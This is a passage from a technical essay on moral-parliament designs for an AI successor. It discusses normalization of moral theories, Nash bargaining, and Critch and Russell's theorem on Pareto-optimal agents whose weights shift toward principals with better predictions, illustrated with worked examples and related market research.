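The paper's solution is normalization, rescaling the theories' utilities until some statistical property is equal. Range normalization equalizes the gap between the best and worst options. Variance normalization equalizes the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and so takes every option into account. Suppose one theory rates one option out of ten 0 and the rest 10, while another rates five options 0 and five 10. Their ranges are the same, so range normalization doesn't change their relative scale. Their variances are 9 and 25, so variance normalization enlarges the first theory's utilities by two thirds relative to the second's, which gives the first theory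 more influence over the option it rates 0.

The paper tentatively favors variance normalization. It gives two precise versions of the idea that every theory should have an equal say, and only variance normalization follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

Either method can give odd results when the list of options changes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who receives four applications and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only humans.

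| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and considers only the first three applications, both methods lead him to fund the disease project. When the migraine research application arrives, it extends the all-species theory's utilities down to −50. Both methods therefore scale that theory's utilities down, and Abdullah now funds the cash transfers, even though he was never going to accept the new application. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest normalizing over only the Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the migraine research. A Nash bargain that starts from the lottery avoids the problem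 in this case because neither delegate would vote for the research.

A successor with fixed weights can't rescale the theories at every decision. It needs what the paper calls broad normalization, which sets the scales once, across all the decisions it might face, according to how probable each is. The paper argues for broad normalization for all agents, with a proof that rescaling at each decision can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

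### Why normalization shouldn't settle the compromise

A fair scale doesn't guarantee that every delegate gains. Treutlein gives an example with two parties who each get 0 if they pursue their own goals separately. The first could give up 1 to benefit the second by 3, but the second has nothing to offer in return. The two parties' utilities have the same variance, so variance normalization counts a unit of utility equally for both, and maximizing the sum requires the first party to make the sacrifice. That party ends up with −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by staying out. Treutlein concludes that the parties should bargain directly over a compromise and then derive the weights from it.

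An example from the *Polymath* thread shows that the same thing can happen in a parliament. The delegates will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. One delegate wants A and C, and cares twice as much about A. The other wants B and D, and cares twice as much about D. The two theories are mirror images, so any method based on statistical properties will put them on the same scale. On that scale, the more important choice is worth 2 to each delegate and the less important one is worth 1.

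Suppose the first delegate's theory has 70 percent credence. With the credences as weights, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.6, so the successor always picks C. It also always picks A over B, which leaves the second delegate with nothing. That delegate would expect 0.45 if the parliament kept voting by lottery, so it would vote against this successor, however fair the method that produced the successor's scales. The Nash bargain with equal exponents and the lottery as the disagreement point also always picks A, but it picks D about two thirds of the time. The first delegate then expects 1.16 and the second 0.68, and both do better than under the lottery.

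A successor's weights alone can't make it follow this bargain. The weights are 2 to 1, and at that ratio C and D score exactly the same, so it can maximize its objective without picking D two thirds of the time.

### When the best bargain lies on a flat edge

On a curved edge, a small error in the weights causes only a small error in what the successor does. If the weights for the hospital budget were 3.03 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, hospitals would get 90.2 percent of the money instead of 90.

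Now suppose returns don't diminish, so each delegate's utility equals their cause's share of the budget. The Pareto-optimal results then lie on a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With (0, 0) as the fallback and the credences as exponents, the Nash bargain is still a 90/10 split. But the weights are 0.9/0.9 and 0.1/0.1, so both equal 1. A successor with equal weights scores every split the same, so it has no reason to choose 90/10 over 50/50. If one weight were even slightly larger, the successor would give that side the whole budget.

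Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for children is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she maximized expected choiceworthiness, she would give every dollar to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60/40, and note that some philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

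One could give the successor a tie-breaking rule, such as splitting the budget 90/10 whenever all splits score the same. That would work only while the tie lasted. If hospitals became one percent better at turning money into health, the tie would disappear and hospitals would get the whole budget.

The two agents who want the universe turned into paperclips or staples raise the same difficulty. In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Wei Dai used them to show that fairness can favour a result on a flat part of the edge. The remedy proposed there is to choose the maximizer by coin flip. This works for any Pareto-optimal result if the odds give the delegates the expected utilities they agreed on. For the budget, the delegates could give a 90 percent chance to a maximizer that funds only hospitals and a 10 percent chance to one that funds only shelters.

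Dai objected that the agents' joint preference then doesn't match that of any maximizer. Together they prefer the coin flip to either of its results, but whichever maximizer they end up with does not. Dai thought the fact that a coin flip can reach any such result distracted from the real task of building an AI that embodies the joint preference itself. Another participant asked what a joint preference was supposed to be.

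A moral parliament's delegates have only the preferences of their own theories, so the right question seems to be whether any delegate prefers a split to a lottery. If returns don't diminish, the human delegate has no preference between 90 percent of the budget and a 90 percent chance of all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. They suggest that such people may not value the money linearly. If a delegate does prefer the split, the edge is curved after all, and the successor will choose the split under some weights. If no delegate prefers it, only whoever set up the parliament is left to object, and they might well be alarmed if the AI gave everything to animal shelters because a lottery with a 10 percent chance of that result came out that way.

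A single draw would also settle every later budget. A participant in the *Polymath* thread observed that when a parliament creates an agent to act for it, all later random results become perfectly correlated. If the parliament drew lots for the budget every year, shelters would get the money about one year in ten, whereas a successor chosen by one draw would fund them every year or never. An animal delegate who wanted at least a few shelters to survive would have good reason to reject the draw and ask for a successor with suitable weights.

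### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Newberry and Ord use a diagram to illustrate their argument that a weighted sum neglects compromises. Each axis shows how choiceworthy the options are according to one of two theories. Option A is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, and option B is the reverse. They shade the region between A and B, where options are at least somewhat choiceworthy on both theories. The maximizer chooses the first option touched by a ruler that is held at the slope set by the weights and slid in from the upper right. If a compromise lies below the line that joins A and B, the ruler always touches A or B first. If it lies above that line, the maximizer chooses it for some slopes, but Newberry and Ord think the range of such slopes is narrow.

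The range of weights that leads a maximizer to choose the compromise depends on how much the delegates value it. The rabies vaccine was worth 7 to both delegates, while the hospital was worth 10 to one and nothing to the other, and the shelter was the reverse. A maximizer chooses the vaccine unless one delegate has more than 70 percent of the total weight, so the range is not very narrow. If the vaccine were worth 5.5 to each, the limit would be 55 percent.

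Nash's rule is not obviously better at selecting the vaccine. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that, with (0, 0) as the fallback and credences as exponents, it selects a compromise of this kind when each theory has between 30 and 70 percent credence. The same is true of a maximizer that uses the credences as weights. The two differ outside that range. At 80 percent credence in the human theory, the maximizer builds the hospital and the animal delegate gets nothing. The Nash bargain is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the vaccine and a one-third chance of the hospital, worth 8 to the human delegate and about 4.7 to the animal delegate. The lottery lies on a flat edge, so the delegates would have to make the draw before installing the successor.

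No set of weights will make the successor choose a vaccine worth only 4 to each delegate, but the delegates lose nothing by this, because both prefer a coin toss between the hospital and the shelter. The person who set up the parliament might still object that the coin toss is certain to produce a result one theory finds barely conscionable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related complaint, that Nash's rule treats a safe option the same as a gamble that every theory expects to end very well or very badly, if the two have the same expected utilities. Someone who still wanted the vaccine would have to forbid lotteries. Nash's rule would then choose it, since 4 times 4 is more than 10 times 0, but a successor with fixed weights still could not.

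## Weights that move toward the delegate who predicted better

So far the delegates have agreed about the facts, which is why their successor could keep the same weights permanently. If they disagree about the facts, constant weights can leave all of them worse off than necessary.

Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 might bet $100 on the answer, even if neither would base any other decision on it. Critch and Russell observe that the year then matters to whoever holds the money. Delegates can make a similar bet through their successor, which can favour one delegate if events turn out as that delegate predicted and another if they don't. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal successor must work this way.

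### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell call the parties who build an agent its principals. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps. At each one it observes something and then acts, and it remembers everything it has observed and done. The principals agree about which observations and actions are possible, but they may disagree about how likely each observation is and what each action would lead to. They also have different utilities. They choose the agent's whole policy before it starts.

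Each principal knows what the other believes, an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical. If Bob heard that Alice was confident about something, he might suspect that she knew more than he did and change his mind. The theorem applies when they still disagree after all such updating, and their priors are the probabilities they hold at that point.

In the example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will soon receive a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either person or split it evenly between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to the person who gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

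| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

The last policy is a bet. Each of them expects a 90 percent chance of getting a cake worth 30, for an expected value of 27, so both prefer the bet to splitting the cake. They have to agree to it before anyone sees the cake, because the loser would have no reason to agree afterwards. A parliament that bargained only when the cake arrived would be too late to make the bet.

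### Why constant weights can't settle the bet

Suppose the robot instead looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores, since neither of them cares about it.

In Critch and Russell's example, how the robot divides the cake depends on r. If r is less than one third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and Alice expects 0. If r is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. If r is more than two thirds, Alice gets the whole cake and Bob expects 0.

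At the two boundaries, the robot could try to restore the bet by breaking ties according to the cake's colour. When r is exactly one third, splitting the cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, so the robot could split a red cake and give Bob the whole of a green one. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. No way of breaking the tie gives Alice more than half the cake, so she can't expect more than 20. When r is exactly two thirds, Bob can't expect more than 20 for the same reason, so no value of r gives both of them 27.

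Choosing randomly between maximizers helps only a little here, although it made some compromises possible when the delegates shared their beliefs. Alice and Bob's best option is to toss a fair coin between the two robots that break ties by colour, one at each boundary. Alice and Bob would then each expect 23.5.

### How the weights move

The theorem covers every Pareto-optimal policy. For each possible action, the agent computes one number per principal and adds them up:

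starting weight × probability of the observations so far × expected utility of the action

It then takes the action with the highest total. Both the probability and the expected utility come from that principal's own beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal policy fits this description for some set of starting weights, and every policy that fits it is Pareto-optimal, except for the wasteful ones that a weight of zero can allow.

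The product of the first two factors is the principal's effective weight. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's effective weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30 × 0.45 = 13.5, giving it to Bob scores 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, and splitting it scores 20 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 10, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the effective weights swap and Bob gets it.

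Under the same rule, there is no bet when Alice and Bob would no longer want one. If half a cake were worth 28, splitting a red cake would score 14 and the robot would split it. Alice and Bob would also have chosen to split it, because a certain 28 is better than an expected 27.

Only the ratio of the delegates' effective weights matters. Each observation multiplies it by the ratio of the probabilities that the two delegates gave to that observation, so small differences compound. If one delegate gives each of ten observations a 60 percent chance, another gives each a 40 percent chance, and all ten occur, the first delegate's weight relative to the second's grows by a factor of about 58. A delegate who gave zero probability to something that happens loses all influence permanently.

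The successor also uses each delegate's own beliefs to work out what an action is worth to that delegate. If the human delegate thinks a new vaccine will work and the animal delegate doubts it, the successor uses the human delegate's odds to estimate the benefit to people and the animal delegate's odds to estimate the benefit to animals. It updates both sets of beliefs as evidence comes in.

### The hidden coin in the proof

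The proof starts from the geometric argument for weights, which also holds when each party calculates expected utility with its own beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy must therefore maximize some weighted sum of the utilities that Alice and Bob each expect before the robot starts. Critch and Russell must then show what such a policy does after it has observed something.

They do this by inventing a single decision problem that starts with the toss of a coin the agent never sees. The coin lands heads with a probability equal to Alice's starting weight. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, and if it lands tails, the same goes for Bob's beliefs and utility.

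A policy's expected utility in this invented problem is Alice's weight times the utility she expects from it, plus Bob's weight times the utility he expects. This is the same weighted sum as before, so any policy that maximizes it is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob.

The rest is standard decision theory for a single agent. At each step, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest expected utility given everything observed so far. To find that action, the agent needs the probability that the coin landed heads. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to Alice's effective weight, which is her starting weight times the probability she gave to the observations. Seeing a red cake raises the probability of heads from 50 to 90 percent.

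In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the theorem easy linear algebra and said the only special thing about it was bothering to think about the question. He guessed that researchers had studied sequences of decisions and differences in belief separately and had rarely combined the two.

### One maximizer with one fixed objective

In the hidden-coin example, the successor can be a single maximizer even though its effective weights move. Its objective is to satisfy Alice if the coin landed heads and Bob if it landed tails. That objective and the starting weights stay fixed, and only its estimate of how the coin landed changes. It behaves as if it should pursue the values of whichever delegate's world is real but is unsure which one that is.

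Each person's utilities have to stay paired with that person's beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob instead averaged their beliefs, so that the robot assigned equal probability to a red cake and a green one, and separately added up their utilities. The robot would then value the bet at 15 for each of them and splitting the cake at 20 for each, so it would refuse a bet that they both want.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers planners who combine people's beliefs and utilities separately. Each person in its model may take many sets of probabilities seriously, some more than others. The paper proves that a planner who respects unanimous preferences can give everyone a positive weight only if at least one set of probabilities is among the most plausible for all of them. Otherwise the planner has to ignore someone, and may end up following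 just one person's preferences even when everyone makes very similar predictions. The agent in Critch and Russell's theorem avoids this because it never merges the delegates' beliefs into one view of the world.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reaches another negative result, about AI systems composed of subagents with different beliefs. It defines a subagent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the subagent gave that outcome. If there are only two possible outcomes and two subagents disagree, no way of pooling their beliefs makes one better off without making the other worse off. Such subagents want whatever they expect, so they have nothing to trade, unlike Alice and Bob, who can both gain because each wants cake regardless of its colour.

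Critch suggests another way to interpret the hidden coin. Many people feel that moral questions have right answers that can be found by observing the world. Someone with several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, who acted on them in a Pareto-optimal way would come to favour some values over others as evidence arrived. This change might feel to them like discovering a moral truth. Critch grants that the interpretation is a little unnatural, since the coin is a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to be done.

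In a moral parliament, a delegate's accurate forecasts are no evidence for its moral theory, just as a red cake is no evidence that Alice deserves cake. It is easier to mistake them for evidence here, because the delegates represent theories that might be correct. After a run of good forecasts, the successor could put 90 percent of the effective weight on a theory to which the people who set up the parliament still gave only 50 percent credence.

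### When the weights stay still

Under shared beliefs, both principals give every series of observations the same probability. Call it P. The total for an action is then

(first weight × P × first expected utility) + (second weight × P × second expected utility)

P multiplies every term and is the same for every action available at that moment, so removing it can't change which action scores highest. Without P, the score is a weighted sum with the starting weights. The agent therefore maximizes the same objective as in Harsanyi's theorem, whatever it observes.

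The weights also stay fixed if the delegates merely give the same probabilities to what the successor observes, even when they disagree about everything else. If Alice and Bob disagreed only about the colour of a cake that the robot would never see, no observation would favour either of them. Likewise, if delegates disagreed about whether an animal feels pain but expected the same results from every experiment the successor could run or read about, their effective weights would never change, but the successor would still use each delegate's own beliefs to judge how much good it was doing.

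### Effective weights as implicit bets

Critch describes a successor of this kind as a device for settling bets. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 percent sure that they won't. Alice can ask for more priority if they appear and offer Bob more priority if they don't. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, her effective weight becomes 4.5 times his if the Horsemen appear and an eighth of his if they don't. The successor settles a bet like this after every observation. If its policy is Pareto-optimal, there is no further bet that both of them would want to add.

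Economists had already found the same arithmetic in betting markets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies people who bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. The market's odds are then an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each bet multiplies a person's wealth by the probability they gave to the result, divided by the probability implied by the market's odds. If Alice and Bob each began with half the money and bet on the cake, a red cake would leave Alice with 90 percent of the money and Bob with 10 percent, which is also how their effective weights end up divided.

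Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such bettors who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs about how often an event would happen. It happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest bettors were those who had put its probability at about two thirds. No bettor had changed their beliefs, so the market had learned only because money moved from the less accurate bettors to the more accurate ones.

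The analogy with money is limited because a delegate often gets nothing from slightly more weight, while a bettor can always buy slightly more with slightly more money. The robot splits the cake whenever Alice's share of the effective weight is between one third and two thirds, so she wouldn't care whether her share was 40 percent or 60 percent. A delegate who was betting weight for its own sake would care only about bets that could move her share across a threshold. The theorem's simple multiplication makes sense only as part of a whole policy that the delegates agree on in advance.

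Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only consumers' beliefs and how heavily they discount the future determine who keeps a share in the long run and who ends up with nothing.

QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* illustrates this with a planner who divides a fixed supply of goods between two people in each of 100 periods. The two start with equal weights but disagree about the distribution of a random number drawn each period. Across 10,000 simulated runs, a person whose belief was correct ended with nearly all the goods. In other simulations, a fair coin decided which of the two distributions each number came from, so both people were wrong. The one whose belief was closer to the truth still had an average share of 92 percent by the end, and would eventually have taken everything. A successor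 could likewise give almost all its effective weight to a badly mistaken delegate if the others were even more mistaken.

### An agent that changed course on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the theorem and tested it in FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. The agent acted for two principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would go as intended. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 percent chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

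In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move slightly lowered the second principal's weight relative to the first's, because the second principal had given the move a probability of 0.8 and the first had given it 1. After eight successful moves, this relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, of its original value. At the ninth frame, the agent turned downward and went to goal 1 instead.

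In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent's first move went wrong. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their effective weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2. The second principal, who was less certain, had lost influence gradually over eight moves in the first run.

Desai and colleagues also asked whether a losing principal would be tempted to abandon the arrangement. At each point in both runs, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times under the losing principal's beliefs and averaged the rewards. On the firm ice, the second principal expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, when their expectations dropped sharply. On the slippery ice, the first principal would have known after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

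These runs confirm that the agent behaves as the theorem requires, but they don't test whether people would accept it. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer wanted more experiments and an environment that the agent could observe only in part, as in the theory, whereas on FrozenLake it always knew where it was. Another reviewer doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

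Principals can gain by lying about their beliefs, as the cake example shows. A third reviewer liked that principals benefit from describing the world accurately, and thought this removed the incentive to cheat. But suppose Alice claims to think red and green equally likely, and the starting weights stay at 0.5 each. A red cake still goes entirely to her, but a green cake now gives her an effective weight of 0.25 against Bob's 0.45, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that the theorem leaves unsolved. A moral parliament could avoid this problem only if its builders could inspect the delegates' beliefs directly.

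### How broad a delegate's prior should be

At the end of 2020, Critch told Filan that individual researchers had taken an interest in the theorem, but that there had been no flurry of follow-up work. The most relevant later work is about markets. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies which investors keep a share of the wealth when some update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and others use no-regret learning. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments so that its average growth rate approaches that of the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight.

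If a Bayesian investor considers a finite number of models and gives the correct one some probability, no-regret learners eventually lose their entire share to that investor. But if the correct model isn't among them, the Bayesian loses everything to any no-regret learner, however small the error. Slight random errors in updating have the same effect.

A broad prior gives delegates some protection. If a delegate gives 1 percent probability to the correct account of how the world works, then however long the successor runs, that delegate will have given the observations at least one hundredth of the probability that the correct account gives them. Their weight relative to a delegate who was certain of the correct account from the start can therefore never fall below one hundredth of its initial value. The first principal on the frozen lake lacked this protection because they gave slipping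 zero probability.

Easley and colleagues also propose altering Bayes' rule slightly so that no model's weight becomes too small to recover, which helps an investor in a market adapt when conditions change. A parliament could likewise set a minimum for each delegate's effective weight. But if the minimum changed what the successor did, the policy would usually no longer be Pareto-optimal, and the delegates could all expect to do better with different starting weights and no minimum. A delegate who thinks conditions may change can include that possibility in their prior instead.

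### How delegates who disagree would vote

The hospital budget shows how the delegates would choose between constant and moving weights. Suppose the human delegate thinks next year has a 20 percent chance of being wet, and the animal delegate thinks it has a 60 percent chance. The weather doesn't affect the value of hospitals or shelters, and the successor will see the weather before spending the money.

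| Successor | Hospitals' share if wet | Hospitals' share if dry | Human delegate expects | Animal delegate expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weights, 3 to 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Moving weights, starting at 3 to 1 | 50% | 97.3% | 0.931 | 0.490 |
| Moving weights, starting at 5 to 1 | 73.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 | 0.348 |

If the weights start at 5 to 1 and then move, both delegates expect to get more than they would with constant weights. The human delegate gives up money in a wet year, which they think unlikely, and gets more in a dry one. The animal delegate accepts the opposite trade. Both would vote to replace the motion for constant weights with one for moving weights.

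The second successor in the table would not pass, because the human delegate would do worse under it than under constant weights. Delegates therefore can't agree on starting weights as if they all held the same beliefs and then let the weights move. They have to bargain over the starting weights again, taking the bets into account.

Delegates with different priors would all reject a successor with constant effective weights in this way, but only if they disagree about something the successor will observe and the disagreement is large enough to matter. If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and both would rather split the cake. The delegates also wouldn't all reject a successor that already gave one of them everything. Bob gets 30 from a robot that always gives him the whole cake, and no bet could improve on that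 for him. With many decisions ahead and many chances to divide resources more finely than half a cake, disagreements too small to matter would be rare.

Preferring moving weights to constant ones is also different from preferring to keep the parliament. If a lottery between equal delegations would otherwise decide who gets the cake, each could expect only 15, so they would accept a successor that always split it if nobody proposed anything better.

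The delegates' shared preference for betting might not impress someone outside the parliament. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that a trade everyone wants is less compelling when they want it because their beliefs differ. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, swapping fruit can leave both better off. When Alice and Bob bet on the cake, one of them is sure to end up with nothing, and their combined utility is 30 whatever the colour, compared with 40 if they split it. No single probability of red would make the bet worth at least 20 to both, so both want it only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

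The delegates have no reason of their own to care about this when they vote, because each expects someone else to lose, but the loser may care a great deal afterwards. Critch and Russell note that contracts that settle bets depend on the parties' willingness to honour them once the results are in. If the parliament only agreed to shift its votes after each observation, delegates who had lost could try to reopen the agreement at any meeting. They could not do this if the parliament had installed a successor, because there would be no more meetings.

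## Deciding whether delegates may disagree about facts

The delegates in a moral parliament have no beliefs until a designer gives them some. Newberry and Ord, for example, stipulate that the delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote, though no lottery takes place. A designer can also choose what the delegates believe about insects, pesticides or rain, and that choice determines whether the successor's weights ever change.

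The delegates could all use the AI's own credences about facts. They would then share the same beliefs, and the weight the successor gives each delegate would stay fixed. Alternatively, each delegate could reason as if their moral theory were correct, along with whatever factual outlook goes with it. Delegates could then disagree about what the successor will observe, and a Pareto-optimal successor would have to shift weight toward those who predict better.

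### Facts hidden inside moral theories

It isn't always obvious which beliefs belong to a theory. Two of Kira's theories differ only over clams. The first, in which she has 30 percent credence, treats their welfare as negligible, and the second, in which she has 10 percent, does not. She might dismiss clams because she thinks they feel nothing, which is a factual claim, or because she thinks their feelings don't matter, which is a moral one.

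Suppose her doubt is purely factual. With shared beliefs, the two versions become a single theory, whose 40 delegates all think there is a 25 percent chance that clams have feelings. If that chance is enough to outweigh the pleasure of eating them, all 40 prefer the curry. With theory-specific beliefs, 30 of the 40 are certain that clams feel nothing, so they prefer the linguine.

Suppose a successor with theory-specific beliefs learns that clams have feelings. Its starting weights match Kira's credences, and delegates whose theories don't mention clams use her overall probability of 25 percent.

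| Theory | Starting weight | Probability given to clams having feelings | Effective weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans count | 40 | 25% | 10 | 40% |
| Pigs count, clams feel nothing | 30 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All animals count | 10 | 100% | 10 | 40% |
| Never eat pork | 20 | 25% | 5 | 20% |

The two theories on which animals matter started with 40 percent of the weight between them and still have it. That seems right, because the discovery isn't evidence that animals' feelings matter more than Kira thought.

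The result depends on what the other delegates believe. Suppose the designer had given the human delegates only a 10 percent probability that clams have feelings, reasoning that people who dismiss animals tend to doubt that animals feel much. Their effective weight would be 4, and their share would fall to 21 percent. They would lose about half their influence because of a mistake about clams that has no bearing on whether only humans matter.

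### Whether delegates would pay for moral research

In an online discussion in 2010, a commenter objected that delegates who all make the same predictions have no reason to seek moral information. Someone who is unsure which values are correct should be willing to give up a lot to find out. But for these delegates, finding out would be like pressing a button that randomly increases some delegates' share of the votes and reduces others'. No delegate can expect to gain by pressing it, so none would give up much to do so.

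If the delegates share beliefs, moral research is like that button. Suppose a parliament gives 60 seats to the theory that only people matter and 40 to the theory that only other animals do. A year of research has a 40 percent chance of raising the animal theory to 70 seats and a 60 percent chance of cutting it to 20. On average, the animal theory ends up with 40 seats, the same as now. The average stays the same for any research, because someone who expected their credence to rise on average should already have raised it.

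The problem can be worse than the commenter suggested. Suppose the parliament divides the hospital budget in proportion to seats, and each delegate's utility is again the square root of their cause's share. The animal delegate expects a utility of 0.603 if the inquiry goes ahead and 0.632 if it doesn't. The human delegate expects 0.756 and 0.775. Both would vote against the inquiry even if it were free, because with diminishing returns, losing seats would lower a delegate's utility more than gaining the same number would raise it.

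The objection that delegates undervalue information applies only to information about which moral theory is correct. Delegates still value ordinary facts. A delegate who wants to protect people will spend resources to learn whether a vaccine works, because the answer helps the parliament choose better by that delegate's standards.

A reply in the same discussion was that each delegate should make predictions as if their own values were correct. Delegates would then expect research to vindicate them, so they would vote to fund it. They would have to commit to their predictions, so they couldn't claim that the research supported them whatever it found. The answer would therefore not be decided in advance, though it might look that way.

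The mathematics behind this reply is sound. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that if a hypothesis is true, evidence will on average raise a person's credence in it, unless the evidence has no bearing on it. In their example, Alice has 10 percent credence that a die is loaded so that it lands on five one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, a single throw has an 80 percent chance of lowering her credence to 9.64 percent. But a five would raise it to 11.76 percent, so her credence after one throw would average 10.064 percent.

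The inquiry works in the same way. By the figures above, it favours the animal theory 70 percent of the time if that theory is correct and 20 percent if it isn't. An animal delegate who assumes that their theory is correct therefore expects 55 seats after the inquiry instead of 40. A human delegate who assumes that the human theory is correct expects 70 instead of 60. Both now have a reason to pay for the inquiry.

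They can't both be right, because the seats they expect add up to 125 out of 100. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, show that such optimism is normal when people start from different beliefs. If there are only two possibilities, each person expects evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, and more informative evidence to bring the other closer still.

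The delegates' optimism is still useful because it reflects the research's value. By the AI's credences, the correct theory has 52 seats on average today and would have 64 after the inquiry. This gain of 12 seats is the average of the two delegates' expected gains, 15 and 10, weighted by the credence in each theory. If the delegates had shared beliefs, they would give this gain no value.

### Whether a moral theory predicts anything

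The reply works only if what the AI observes would depend on which theory is correct. A purely moral claim doesn't seem to predict the result of any experiment. Whether or not animals matter morally, a bee has the same nerve cells and responds to injury in the same way. If each result is equally likely under both theories, the evidence is uninformative in Francetich and Kreps's sense. The animal delegate then expects to have 40 seats after any experiment, even if they assume that animals matter.

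In that case, the experiment can't change the AI's credences in the two theories either. It provides no moral information for the delegates to undervalue, so the original objection doesn't apply to it.

The philosophical inquiry was different because the example assumed that careful thinkers are more likely to endorse a moral theory if it is correct. Someone who believes that people can detect moral truths, however unreliably, may accept this assumption, but someone who thinks that moral opinions come entirely from upbringing and evolution probably won't, and would take the inquiry's verdict to show only what philosophers believe.

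Theory-specific beliefs therefore make less difference than they appear to. If each delegate takes the AI's credences and adds only the assumption that their moral theory is correct, the delegates will still agree about pesticides, vaccines and the weather. The weights would change only when the successor observed something connected to moral truth, such as the outcome of an inquiry. To make delegates disagree about insects, the designer has to give them different factual views in addition to their values, such as views about what kind of nervous system can feel pain.

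### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Delegates who disagree about facts can all vote for a plan that is bad for them. In a case adapted from Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform whose effects depend on whether a trade deal goes through. The status quo is worth 0 to each. Ann is 80 percent sure the deal will go through, and Bob is 80 percent sure it won't.

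| | Deal goes through | Deal fails | Expected value by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | 10 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | −40 | −40 | |

Ann and Bob both vote for the reform, but one will gain 30 and the other will lose 70 whether or not the deal happens. An AI that thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect each to lose 20. If Ann and Bob agreed on the probability of a deal, at least one would vote against the reform, because Ann supports it only if that probability is at least 70 percent and Bob only if it is at most 30 percent.

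The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob disagree about what is likely and also about what is good, and the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin and Pivato give a milder example in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Under a plan, each of two people gains 20 in the situation they consider 60 percent likely and loses 10 in the other, so each expects to gain 8. Mongin and Pivato think relying on this agreement is dubious, because the two people want the plan for opposite reasons.

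*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proposes a more lenient test, which a plan passes if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. Ann and Bob's reform fails this test. Mongin and Pivato's example passes, because if both people thought the two situations equally likely, each would still expect to gain 5. But a plan can pass even if someone loses by the AI's own credences. If the AI were 90 percent sure of one of the two situations in Mongin and Pivato's example, it would expect one of the people to lose 7.

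### Why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs

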